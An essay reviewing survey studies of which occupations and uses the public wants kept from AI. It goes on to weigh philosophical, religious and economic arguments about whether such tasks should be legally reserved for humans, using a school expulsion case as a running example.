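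*People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* lists nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the jobs that people are reluctant to automate, though they don't find the idea strongly repugnant. These examples suggest several kinds of practical worry. For the reactor, participants may not have believed in the superior AI they were told to imagine, or may have thought that a machine that is better on average could still fail catastrophically. For the bakery, they may want bread that a person made, or they may want the baker to keep the job. Wanting to protect someone's livelihood doesn't fit either of Friis and Riley's categories, because it is neither a doubt about AI's performance nor a belief that machines must not bake.

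In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), participants explained in writing whether AI should do certain things, including replace lawyers, primary school teachers and telemarketers. The researchers then sorted the explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats some actions as right or wrong in themselves. Asking the same questions about bakers could show whether people are more concerned about the bread or about what happens to the baker.

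### When people think the machine is better

Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson tested more directly how much performance matters. They asked 9,000 people to choose a human or an algorithm to approve a loan or to decide whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Search Engine Journal's *The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers’ Jobs*, people favoured the human by 4.3 percentage points for the loan and 7.6 for the release decision, even with performance held equal.

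| What participants believed | Loan | Release before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms do better | 54% chose the algorithm | 56% chose the algorithm |
| Humans do better | 59% chose the human | 63% chose the human |

Beliefs about performance affect whether people choose a human or an algorithm, but 44% of those who thought algorithms performed better still chose a human to decide on release. Some of them may have been responding to other features of the options, such as how equally each decision-maker treated racial groups, although that mattered least of the features the experiment varied. The rest seem to want a human for reasons other than accuracy.

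### Fears in 20 countries

Friis and Riley surveyed only Americans. For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024), Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries how much they feared AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist, on a scale from 0 to 100. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. AI judges were the most or second most feared in every country, and AI journalists the least or second least feared in 17 of the 20.

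Dong and colleagues suspected that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the traits the job needs. They asked people how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good worker in each occupation should be, and how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential. They then counted the traits on which people thought AI could be good enough. If someone says a care worker should be 90 out of 100 for warmth and AI could reach 60, warmth is a mismatch. It would also be a mismatch if AI could reach 89, because the count doesn't include the size of the gap.

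Each extra trait on which AI seemed good enough went with about one point less fear. The number of such traits explained only 0.4% of the variation in individual answers, but 40% of the variation in average answers across the 120 combinations of country and occupation. Averaging raises the share explained because it cancels out many differences between individuals, such as an anxious temperament or a habit of choosing high numbers. The 40% also includes general differences between occupations, such as AI judges being feared more than AI journalists almost everywhere. After allowing for those differences, the number of traits explained about 15%.

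So the theory partly explains why Indians and Germans might react differently to AI doctors, but it explains almost nothing about why two people in the same country do. It did not hold in China, Japan and Turkey, where fear did not fall as the traits matched better. Dong and colleagues point out that a few exceptions among 20 countries could be due to chance. They also found no significant link between fear and national income, religiosity or progress in AI, although 20 countries are too few to rule out a modest one.

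People also fear AI judges more than the theory predicted. A judge who is fair, competent and intelligent meets most of the requirements on the list, so people must want something else. They may want a judge whom others can hold responsible, or one with a recognised right to rule on other people's lives.

### One hundred uses of AI

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied specific uses instead of whole occupations. They wrote 100 descriptions, from drafting office e-mails to launching nuclear weapons. Twenty were about how to treat AI itself, such as whether to thank it. Each of the 589 Americans in the final sample saw 12 descriptions, ticked any of five qualities that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), and then rated how acceptable each one was from 1 to 7.

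| Use of AI | Acceptability | Ticked "risky" | Ticked "unnatural" | Ticked "reduces accountability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% | 62% |
| A robot caring for children | 1.89 | 86% | 78% | 47% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 50% | 67% |
| An AI psychologist as the main source of support | 3.14 | 81% | 42% | 31% |
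| Emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 58% | 20% |
| Drug discovery | 4.89 | 42% | 14% | 29% |

Together, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses. Eriksson and colleagues got this figure by predicting each use's acceptability from a formula fitted to the other 99. With only risk and benefit in the formula, the figure was 69.6%, so people care about more than risk and benefit. Reduced accountability significantly lowered acceptance when organisations used AI, but not when individuals used it in their private lives. This difference is consistent with the unexplained fear of AI judges.

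The 91.4% is suspiciously high, because the same people ticked the qualities and then rated acceptability a few minutes later. Someone who dislikes a use may tick "risky" to express disapproval. A use with many opponents would then seem riskier than one with few, even if the risks were the same.

Suppose that, for any use of AI, 80% of the people who find it unacceptable tick "risky" and 20% of those who find it acceptable do. If 90% of raters reject a use, 74% of all raters will tick "risky". If 10% reject it, 26% will. The ticks would then predict acceptability very well without measuring risk.

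To check for this, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the share of ticks separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaged the two shares with equal weight. In the example, both uses now score 50%, so the false pattern disappears. With the real data, the five qualities still predicted 46.6% of the variation. The drop from 91.4% to 46.6% shows roughly how much of the first figure came from people's ticks matching their verdicts.

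The stricter figure, 46.6%, is probably too low. About 70 people rated each use, and when nearly all of them rejected it, the share among those who accepted it depended on a handful of answers. Random errors from such small numbers weaken any prediction. The true figure is likely to be between the two, which still makes public reactions to a new use of AI fairly predictable. But the stricter figure is just below the 50% standard that Eriksson and colleagues set in advance for their main test, so their summary's phrase "very accurately predicted" is true only of the more generous figure.

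### Emotional, moral or novel?

Most of the off-limits jobs that Friis and Riley name are emotionally or morally demanding. Childcare workers and family therapists respond to other people's feelings, administrative law judges make contested decisions that they have to justify, and clergy do both. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership as common features of the off-limits jobs.

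A job's need for novel judgement is a poor guide to whether the public wants it kept from AI. Biostatisticians often have to devise an analysis that no manual describes, but they scored 2.54, about the same as switchboard operators. Drug discovery was among the more acceptable uses in Eriksson and colleagues' survey. According to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, people do not want AI to replace artists. If they accept AI doing original work in a laboratory, originality is unlikely to be the reason, and they probably care about who made the picture.

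The score for athletes, 5.52, is harder to explain, because a sprinter's race demands little empathy, moral reasoning or originality. Motorcycles have been faster than sprinters for over a century, but people still watch sprinters to see what a human body can do. A robot that ran faster would be doing a different job, so the instruction to imagine AI that "outperforms" an athlete hardly makes sense.

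Dealing with grieving families seems to explain only part of why people want funeral directors to be human. Much of the job, such as washing and dressing the body, happens out of the family's sight, and many people would dislike a machine doing that too. This work follows a well-established procedure, and the dead person has no feelings to respond to. People seem to care that a human shows respect for the dead, even when nobody is watching, and none of the three demands measures this.

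The same may be true of clergy. A priest who hears confession has to listen well, but many churches also require ordination, and empathy cannot substitute for it. Dong and colleagues' results support treating clergy as a special case. Across the 20 countries they studied, people feared AI religious workers about as much as AI journalists, who were among the least feared. But clergy have the highest of the ten published American repugnance scores. A believer can consider an AI priest wrong or absurd without fearing it, so surveys about fear and surveys about repugnance can produce different lists of jobs to protect.

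People don't always reject AI for emotionally or morally demanding work. They seem to object more to depending on AI than to being comforted by it. Emotional support from AI in a crisis scored 4.25 for acceptability, slightly above neutral, while an AI psychologist as the main source of support scored 3.14. More than twice as many people ticked "risky" for the psychologist as for crisis support.

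People also distinguish between kinds of moral work. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 302 participants considered AI either for checking that others follow moral rules or for making moral decisions. Average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding. Participants who considered checking were more likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives. The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists fraud examiners with school psychologists as jobs where AI is capable and the public resists, although the experiment suggests that fraud examiners should be fairly acceptable to automate. One explanation is that, besides checking records, they may interview suspects and give evidence in court.

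This is a general weakness of rating occupations. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their own use of AI and found that they would accept it for some tasks but not others. One lecturer would get key points for a lecture from AI but not the whole lecture, which "wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would let AI extend an existing promotional image but not create a whole poster.

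The published repugnance scores cover too few of the 940 occupations to test the pattern properly. Researchers could test it by comparing the full set of scores with workers' ratings of emotional, moral and novelty demand. They would also need to measure whether a service still counts as the same one when a machine provides it, which the three demands leave out.

### The task or the respondent?

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues doubt that people judge each use of AI on its merits. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they report two studies of attitudes to four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. According to an earlier summary of the same research, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses (AI art, AI companions and legal AI).

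Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also found that a single underlying score best described people's attitudes. People who strongly object to AI art, for example, also tend to object to legal AI, although the two have little in common. The researchers conclude that people have a general moral reaction first and find reasons for it afterwards.

This seems to contradict Eriksson and colleagues, who explain acceptability by the qualities of each use. But the two teams are explaining different things. In an exam, some questions are harder than others and some students are better than others, and both facts affect the marks. The rating that person $p$ gives to use $u$ can be split up in the same way:

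$$r_{pu} = m + a_u + b_p + e_{pu}$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_u$ is how acceptable the use is compared with other uses, $b_p$ is how favourable the person is to AI in general, and $e_{pu}$ is everything else. Eriksson and colleagues predict $a_u$, while the single score in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* describes $b_p$. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The other 63.3% came from differences between people, particular likes and dislikes, and chance.

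The two theories conflict over the reasons people give. If the moral reaction comes first, people may tick "risky" to justify it. In Eriksson and colleagues' data, this seems to happen more with some qualities than others. People who accepted a use and people who rejected it largely agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69), but agreed much less on which were more beneficial (0.20). Opponents may be denying benefits they would otherwise recognise, or supporters may be imagining benefits that don't exist.

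A general dislike of AI could also inflate the repugnance scores. Suppose 15% of raters give AI a 7 in every job and the other 85% give one occupation an average of 3.6. That occupation then averages 4.1, just above neutral, although most of its raters lean the other way. Such people can make up at most about a fifth of raters, because file clerks averaged 2.17, and a larger share of 7s would push that average higher even if everyone else gave file clerks a 1. General dislike also can't explain why clergy scored 3.7 points more than file clerks, because Friis and Riley assigned occupations at random, so opponents of AI were about as likely to rate one as the other.

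The ranking of occupations is therefore more trustworthy than the number that count as off limits. If Americans became more hostile to AI in general, every score might rise by half a point. Clergy would still score far above file clerks, but many occupations now classed as ambivalent would be classed as repugnant. The share that is off limits would then rise above 12% without any change in what people think of particular jobs.

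### Does experience make people more accepting?

In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, people with more experience of AI tended to find its uses more acceptable. The correlation was 0.22, so general experience accounts for about 5% of the differences in acceptance between people. The typical correlation between experience of a particular use and acceptance of that use was 0.34 for uses in private life and 0.21 for uses by organisations. People with experience of a use also tended to see it as more beneficial and less risky, dishonest and unnatural.

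Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people try what seems acceptable and then accept it more. This is plausible, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether experience or acceptance came first. Someone who finds AI companions disgusting won't try one, so the people with experience are mostly those who never objected. The link between experience and acceptance is better evidence for AI used by organisations, because people often can't choose whether a company uses it on them. But enthusiasts are still more likely to work for firms that use a lot of AI, and to notice it.

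Familiarity doesn't guarantee acceptance. Hiring without human review had one of the higher experience ratings among the workplace uses, at 2.31 out of 5, but scored only 2.73 out of 7 for acceptability. Replacing a worker with more efficient AI scored 2.40 for experience and 3.68 for acceptability. People whose job applications were rejected by software may know the practice well and resent it for that reason. To find out whether experience with AI makes people more accepting of it, researchers would have to give some people access at random and survey them again months later.

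### National polls in 2026

AI is far more widely used in 2026 than it was a few years ago, but more Americans view it negatively than positively. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys and finds this pattern in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The results depend partly on the answers offered, since 37% of Pew's respondents chose the middle answer and surveys without a middle option get more positive answers.

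Much of the worry about AI is about jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of US workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of over 7,300 adults, in which general feeling about AI scored 42 out of 100. Respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs.

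In a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten said the government should make it a priority to protect US workers and keep AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans want to slow AI down, not stop it, and are optimistic about what it could do for science.

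These results are hard to reconcile with majority support for automating 58% of occupations. The public may have become more opposed to automation since Friis and Riley published their paper in October 2025. Friis and Riley also told participants to assume that AI was better and cheaper, while the polls ask about AI as people know it. And Friis and Riley did not ask whether people would accept AI in their own jobs. When Shao and colleagues asked workers about their own tasks, fewer than half of the tasks had a positive average rating for automation. Riley says that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening".

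Participants also considered one occupation at a time. Someone can sensibly agree that AI should replace cashiers, lorry drivers and clerks when asked about each group separately, if it does the work better, because those workers could find other jobs. The same person might object strongly if all three groups in her town lost their jobs in the same year.

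## Does it follow that AI should not be allowed to do these tasks?

A headteacher has to decide whether to expel a fourteen-year-old who brought a knife to school. The boy says that older pupils had been following him home. Many people would say that the decision needs empathy, moral judgement and some fresh thinking, since the school's rules don't mention frightened children. They might conclude that AI must not be allowed to make it. Their reasoning has five steps:

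1. People judge that the task needs emotional, moral or novel judgement.
2. So the task does need it.
3. AI can't supply it.
4. Nobody should give a task to something that can't supply what the task needs.
5. If giving AI the task is wrong, the law should forbid it.

The argument supports a ban only if every step holds.

### Do people know what a task needs?

A rating records what people believe about a task, and they may be wrong. Waytz and Norton changed how comfortable people were with robots doing a job just by describing the job as emotional or analytical. Parents may picture expulsion as a long conversation between a pupil and the head teacher, while the head teacher knows that many cases are decided using an incident form and a fixed scale of punishments.

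However, people partly decide what a task is for. If pupils and parents think an expulsion must include a hearing before someone who knows the pupil, an accurate verdict from a file leaves part of the task undone. This argument applies only to beliefs about a task's purpose, not to beliefs about method, such as the belief that only a person with empathy can tell whether the pupil is lying. An experiment could show that software does that better.

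### Can AI supply it?

Recent AI has weakened this step of the argument more than any other. People rate AI's messages as kinder than those of trained humans, a small panel of ethics experts found its advice about as useful as a professional ethicist's, and in November 2026 Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. As far as researchers can tell, AI still doesn't care about anybody, and nobody can hold it to account as they can a headteacher. So the step may hold for caring and accountability, but it fails for much of the skill people usually mean by judgement.

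A limit based on AI's lack of skill is no longer justified once AI acquires the skill. If a school board bans AI because AI misreads frightened teenagers, that reason disappears once AI misreads them less often than headteachers do. The board could say in advance what evidence would change its mind, such as a comparison of AI and headteachers on 500 past cases where the truth later came out. Otherwise, a safety rule could stay in force for decades because nobody had a reason to review it.

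Making fewer mistakes on average may not be enough, though. Suppose headteachers wrongly expel 10 accused pupils in 100, more or less at random, and an AI system wrongly expels only 5, all of them pupils who explain themselves badly in writing. An innocent pupil who writes badly may then have no chance of being cleared. There is also no list of correct answers to moral questions, so testers can't prove that AI judges them as well as people do. These are good reasons for stricter tests and a slower handover, but better evidence could still justify removing the limit.

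### Must AI have the qualities a person would need?

The fourth step is less obvious than it sounds, because the people who usually do a task may need an ability that the task itself doesn't require. A human driver, for example, needs good eyesight, but a driverless taxi can use radar. A head teacher may need empathy to find out why the boy carried a knife, while software might find out by checking camera footage of the school gate.

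People who lack the qualities these tasks are judged to need also do them every day. An exhausted head teacher who dislikes a pupil may still be allowed to expel him. Insisting on a person can also leave people worse off if the alternative to AI is nobody, as it is for many people waiting for therapy.

The conclusion does follow when someone is owed a person's judgement, and not only a good result. An apology from something that isn't sorry is defective, however well it reads. A defendant in a jury trial has a right to be judged by fellow citizens, and software wouldn't satisfy that right even if it detected guilt more accurately. Expulsion may be similar, if the school owes the boy a hearing before someone who will listen and has to face him afterwards.

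### Should the law forbid whatever is wrong?

Hardly anyone thinks the law should ban everything that is wrong. Breaking a promise to a friend is wrong, but nobody wants the police involved. A ban on AI would also need inspectors and a definition of what is banned, and it would stop harmless uses along with harmful ones. Clergy scored highest on Friis and Riley's repugnance scale among the occupations with published scores, yet a law against AI priests seems unnecessary, because a church can refuse to have one and a believer who dislikes an AI sermon can go to another church.

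Leaving the matter to individual choice works badly when providers compete or when the person affected can't go elsewhere. Every private school might prefer people to handle discipline, but if AI is cheaper, each school that keeps people in that role risks losing parents to its rivals. All the schools might then welcome a rule that binds them equally. A prisoner can't choose a different parole board. A ban is easiest to defend when people can't refuse the service, the harm is serious and hard to undo, and milder rules have failed.

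### Limits that survive an equally good machine

Even if AI's results were as good as a good headteacher's, the arguments from meaningful work, human relationships and responsibility would still hold, because they don't depend on AI being worse. But they apply to fewer tasks than people tend to assume. A worker's enjoyment of a job doesn't oblige customers to keep using that worker, a passenger has no relationship with the check-in staff, and a named official can be held responsible for a system without deciding every case.

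The argument that some decisions require legal authority, and not just good judgement, also survives. A judge can send someone to prison because a constitution gives judges that power, and a passer-by can't, even one who would reach a better verdict. This argument mainly limits who can decide to automate a task. It rules out an agency quietly handing its decisions to software, but not a parliament openly giving software the power to decide parking appeals.

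People in positions of power can also refuse orders. On 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German officer in charge of passport control at a Berlin border crossing, opened the gate to a crowd without orders. An automatic gate that worked perfectly would have stayed shut. Many officials obey terrible orders, and engineers could build software that refuses some of those orders, but the government giving them would probably also control the software. The chance that a person will refuse is a strong reason to keep people in decisions about force and imprisonment, though it has little bearing on therapy or product design.

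### Weizenbaum's case against computer judges and therapists

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made the best-known argument that some tasks should stay with people, whatever computers can do. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in each sentence and used simple rules to turn the user's words into a reply, often a question. A remark about "everybody" could produce "Who in particular are you thinking of". Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, says Weizenbaum was startled that people quickly became emotionally involved with the program.

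In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks". He wrote that even their correct decisions would rest on "bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*).

Some of Weizenbaum's reasons may last longer than others. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* quotes his line that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody knows how to make computers wise. The word "now" means this limit could expire. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum says he sees no bound on how intelligent a computer could become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer learns about the world differently from a person.

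His most durable reason is his fear that machine therapy would teach patients to see themselves as mere objects, and that this would greatly harm human culture. He compared this with lobotomy, a brain operation that "cured" some mental disorders but did terrible harm. A therapy program could get excellent results on symptoms and still damage people's idea of themselves.

John McCarthy of Stanford University, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was not persuaded. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) points out that people who are deaf and blind from an early age experience the world very differently from others, yet develop surprisingly similar views of it. He also says that lobotomy doesn't cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personality. He asks whether it is immoral to try to write a psychiatric program if its makers test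 its benefits and side effects as carefully as those of a new medicine.

McCarthy's question improves the dispute by making part of it testable. If machine therapy makes patients think of themselves as objects, researchers can ask them about it before and after treatment. Trials of AI therapy have so far mostly measured symptoms and well-being, so they neither confirm nor refute Weizenbaum's fear. A change in the whole culture would also be very hard to detect in a twelve-week trial. But the fear is still a prediction, and a weak reason to deny treatment to someone who has no therapist.

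In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Benjamin Kuipers (1976) agreed that a computer would make an unsuitable judge or psychiatrist because it shared too little culture with its clients, but he called this a technical judgement, not a moral one. Language models have since narrowed this cultural gap by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Kuipers also insisted, in an argument that holds up much better today, that a human must answer for anything a machine does until somebody works out what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility.

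Weizenbaum's moral premise was that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan criticised this premise in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), pointing out that it is sometimes better to treat people as anonymous, as in voting. The same is true when an examiner marks papers without seeing the names. Buchanan also disliked Weizenbaum's appeal to an "inner voice" that tells people when to refuse, because nobody else can check what it told them.

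Weizenbaum's argument is therefore stronger for therapy, where the patient's view of themselves is part of the treatment, than for loans. His record on speech recognition is also mixed. According to lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, he gave it as an example of an application to avoid. It now helps many people, including those who can't type. But he also predicted that governments would use it to eavesdrop, and its popularity doesn't prove him wrong about that. A law against eavesdropping would address that danger while letting people keep using the technology.

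### Pope Leo XIV on life, freedom and force

Pope Leo XIV has proposed another limit that doesn't depend on how well AI performs. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), a speech on 30 October to a meeting on AI, he said that people must never delegate certain decisions. He asked for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of any decision about life, freedom or force. The English wording comes from Silverman (2026), *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*.

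Overseeing a decision is different from refusing to delegate it. If software sets bail in every case and a judge checks a sample, the court has delegated the decisions but kept some oversight. For killing, the Pope clearly sets the stricter standard, that the decision must not be delegated. His encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), rules out leaving a choice to kill to "opaque or automated processes", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). In the October speech he also encouraged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. For decisions about freedom, much depends on the words "effective" and "informed", which rule out an official who signs files unread.

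Leo XIV gives reasons that would still apply if AI improved. He says AI systems don't experience joy or pain and don't know from the inside what responsibility means. He also says that when an agency puts someone on a list of suspects, it risks reducing them to a piece of data, and that giving AI legal personality would leave people who suffer harm confronting a faceless entity. Someone who doesn't share his religion can accept the point about responsibility, and can read the point about data as a demand that officials look at the whole case.

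The main difficulty is deciding which machines the limit should cover, because many affect human life. An airbag fires within milliseconds, and an automatic insulin pump adjusts a patient's dose overnight. Requiring a person to approve each action would kill people. People can oversee such devices only by testing them, setting their limits and being able to withdraw them. Much closer control makes sense when a system singles out a person to imprison or attack. Pope Francis's 2024 rule that no machine should ever choose to take a human life is narrower and easier to apply, but it does not cover imprisonment.

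Leo XIV thinks people already know many of the ethical principles and mainly lack institutions to apply them. He asks for shared standards, independent supervision, and remedies for those who are harmed. Without these, a government could describe almost any arrangement as human oversight.

### Repugnance as a reason for rules

Some people oppose AI in a job simply because they find the idea repugnant, without any theory about dignity or responsibility. Weizenbaum relied on this feeling too. In an early article, discussed by Downes, he proposed rejecting research that "every civilized person" should be disgusted even to contemplate, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer. Doctors now use implants that connect paralysed people's brains to computers to help them communicate.

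The American bioethicist Leon Kass wrote the best-known defence of repugnance, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), as an argument against human cloning. He concedes that "Revulsion is not an argument", but thinks that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. His examples include incest between consenting adults and eating human flesh. Few people could fully justify their horror at these, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. According to McConnell and Kennett's *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance* (2016), Kass puts the whole burden of argument on those who would dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

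His critics reply that disgust has also supported racism, an objection set out in *The Yuck Factor and the Evolution of Moral Disgust* (2009). Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% in 2021. A law based on the feelings of 1958 would have done great harm to couples who were harming nobody. Kass admits that people now calmly accept some things they once found repugnant, though he adds that this isn't always for the better. But people need reasons to tell wise repugnance from prejudice, and once they have good reasons, the repugnance adds little.

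Repugnance is more useful as a warning. If most people recoil from AI childcare, they may have noticed something that performance tests miss, perhaps that small children need to form a bond with someone who stays. Researchers can look for that harm, and rules can be based on what they find. If careful research finds no harm, the feeling still matters to the people who have it, but it is a poor reason to stop other parents from using AI childcare. Kass also objected to in vitro fertilisation, which has since helped millions of people have children.

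In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, the economist Alvin Roth (2007) studies transactions that some people want and others want to prevent. He treats this repugnance as a fact that shapes markets, whether or not it is wise. In 1998, for example, Californians voted by 60% to 40% to stop restaurants selling horsemeat, although eating it was voluntary.

Roth's examples show that repugnance can fade or grow. Many people once objected to charging interest on loans. Life insurance seemed like betting on a death, and it gave the beneficiary a motive for murder. Lawmakers dealt with the motive by restricting who could benefit, and life insurance became ordinary. Indentured servitude was once a common way for Europeans to pay for passage to America, but the law now forbids people to sell themselves into it. Roth notes that repugnance can last a very long time, but that institutions can change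 quickly once it fades. Nobody can tell from today's surveys whether AI therapists will become accepted like life insurance or forbidden like indentured servitude.

Roth also helped design a way around the repugnance people feel toward selling kidneys, which most countries forbid. If a husband can't give his wife a kidney because their blood types don't match, and another couple has the same problem, each husband may be able to give a kidney to the other's wife. Both patients get transplants without anyone paying for a kidney, and transplant doctors accept the arrangement.

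Something similar may work for AI, since nearly everyone in Friis and Riley's survey accepted AI that helps workers. The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises companies to keep human contact in morally sensitive tasks and to present AI as augmentation. Keeping human contact changes the service, but presenting AI as augmentation could change only the label. A therapist who merely reads out AI's replies, for example, is still giving clients what they object to.

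### Whose judgement should count

In the 1990s, French authorities banned dwarf tossing, in which customers pay to throw a person with dwarfism. One man who earned his living this way took his challenge to the United Nations Human Rights Committee. He said that there was no other work for him in France and that dignity consists in having a job. According to Roth, the committee sided with France because the ban protected public order and human dignity. The public's objection prevailed even though the worker and his customers were willing.

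Disputes about AI usually divide workers from customers. Workers may want to keep a task that customers would happily give to a machine, or be glad to lose one that customers want a person to do. A majority vote would be a poor way to settle these disputes, because some people have far more at stake than others. In the expulsion case, the boy could lose his schooling and the other pupils could be in danger. The headteacher's view is valuable because they know the most about the school, but that knowledge doesn't give them a right to keep the task.

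When adults buy a service for themselves, they should usually be the ones to choose between a human and AI. When Wenger and colleagues let people choose, about 60% wanted a reply from a human and 40% did not, so either banning AI or offering only AI would have overruled many of them. Workers should have a strong say in how AI changes their jobs, but not a veto over what customers may buy. The wider public has the best claim to decide when the state uses force, when taxpayers provide the service, or when children can't choose for themselves.

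Customers' choices can also affect other customers. If most clients switch to cheap AI therapy, too few human therapists may remain for people who need one. A health service could pay to keep enough therapists in practice, which would protect those people without forcing everyone else to see a human therapist.

### Who pays for a reserved job

Suppose a state allows only human judges to decide appeals about disability benefits. It has ten judges who each decide 500 appeals a year, but 6,000 people appeal each year, so the queue grows by 1,000 a year. After three years, 3,000 people are waiting, which is more than seven months' work for the judges. The delay caused by requiring human judges falls on disabled people, who may need the money for rent.

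The state could hire two more judges at taxpayers' expense. If the public wants human judges for its own moral reasons, this is much fairer than making applicants wait. Alternatively, AI could grant the clearest appeals and leave every refusal to a judge. If 40% are clear, AI would grant 2,400 a year and the judges would decide 3,600. AI could also grant 1,200 of the waiting appeals at once, and the judges could use their spare capacity to clear the other 1,800 in under sixteen months. Some of AI's grants would be mistakes, but taxpayers can bear those more easily than an applicant can bear a wrongful refusal.

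In private markets, reserving a job for humans keeps prices higher. If a human therapist charges $150 a session and an AI costs $5, banning the AI makes little difference to people who can afford $150, but it leaves people who have only $5 without therapy. If the AI would also have made fewer mistakes, customers get worse results as well.

Reserving jobs for humans could also favour workers who are already well off. In *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, Friis and Riley find that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately many White and female workers. They conclude that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women.

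Defenders of reserving jobs for humans can reply that otherwise the rich will have human teachers and therapists while the poor have machines. This is a serious worry if human attention is valuable in itself. But banning the machines doesn't give a poor family a human therapist. Public funding would, and the people who can afford to pay for it would do so.

### Economists who would steer AI

Some economists want to protect workers by influencing which kinds of AI companies build. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that machines designed to imitate people make workers easier to replace. Workers then lose bargaining power, and wealth and power pass to whoever controls the machines. Machines that let people do new things can raise output just as much while keeping workers indispensable. He thinks engineers, managers and governments all have too much incentive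 to favor machines that imitate people.

Taxes are part of the incentive to automate. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of over 25%, and equipment and software at about 5%. As a simplified example, suppose an employer pays these taxes on top of the pre-tax cost. A worker who costs $100 before tax then costs $125, and software that costs $110 costs $115.50. The employer buys the software, although it uses more resources than the worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for technologies that displace workers without raising productivity much.

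Making the two tax rates more equal is the most convincing part of this programme, because nobody has to decide which tasks are essentially human. Steering research is harder, because the same language model can help a lawyer draft a contract and help the lawyer's client do without a lawyer. Augmentation may also be temporary. If AI alone eventually does a task better than a person with AI, the employer has the same reason as before to automate and save the expense of the person.

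The economists are also addressing a different question from the one in the five-step argument, because they care about wages and power. They may want to protect a warehouse worker whose job needs little empathy, and their case gives no special reason to protect therapists or judges.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Anton Korinek and Megan Juelfs consider a more extreme future, in which machines can do almost any job for less than a person could live on. Some jobs, which they call "nostalgic", might remain because people prefer a human to do them. These could pay well if rich customers value them highly, but there may not be nearly enough for everyone who needs an income.

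Korinek and Juelfs would therefore distribute income in other ways, such as benefits or widely shared ownership of capital, and let people stop working, beginning with those who produce little and dislike their jobs. If work provides friendship or political stability, governments might have reason to encourage it for a time, but they think that in the long run society should find other sources of both. On this view, reserving jobs for people is a poor substitute for an income policy. Jobs that survive because customers prefer a person don't need a ban on machines either, although customers need to know whether a person is doing the work.

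### A ban compared with weaker measures

The school in the knife case has several options short of keeping AI out altogether.

| Measure | What the school must do | When it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tell the family what part AI played | The family can't refuse or go elsewhere |
| Right to choose a person | Offer a human decision on request | Asking costs money, causes delay or seems risky |
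| Human review | Have someone with time and authority reconsider the case | The reviewer nearly always agrees with AI |
| Ban | Have a person make every decision | People decide less fairly, or the school has too few staff |

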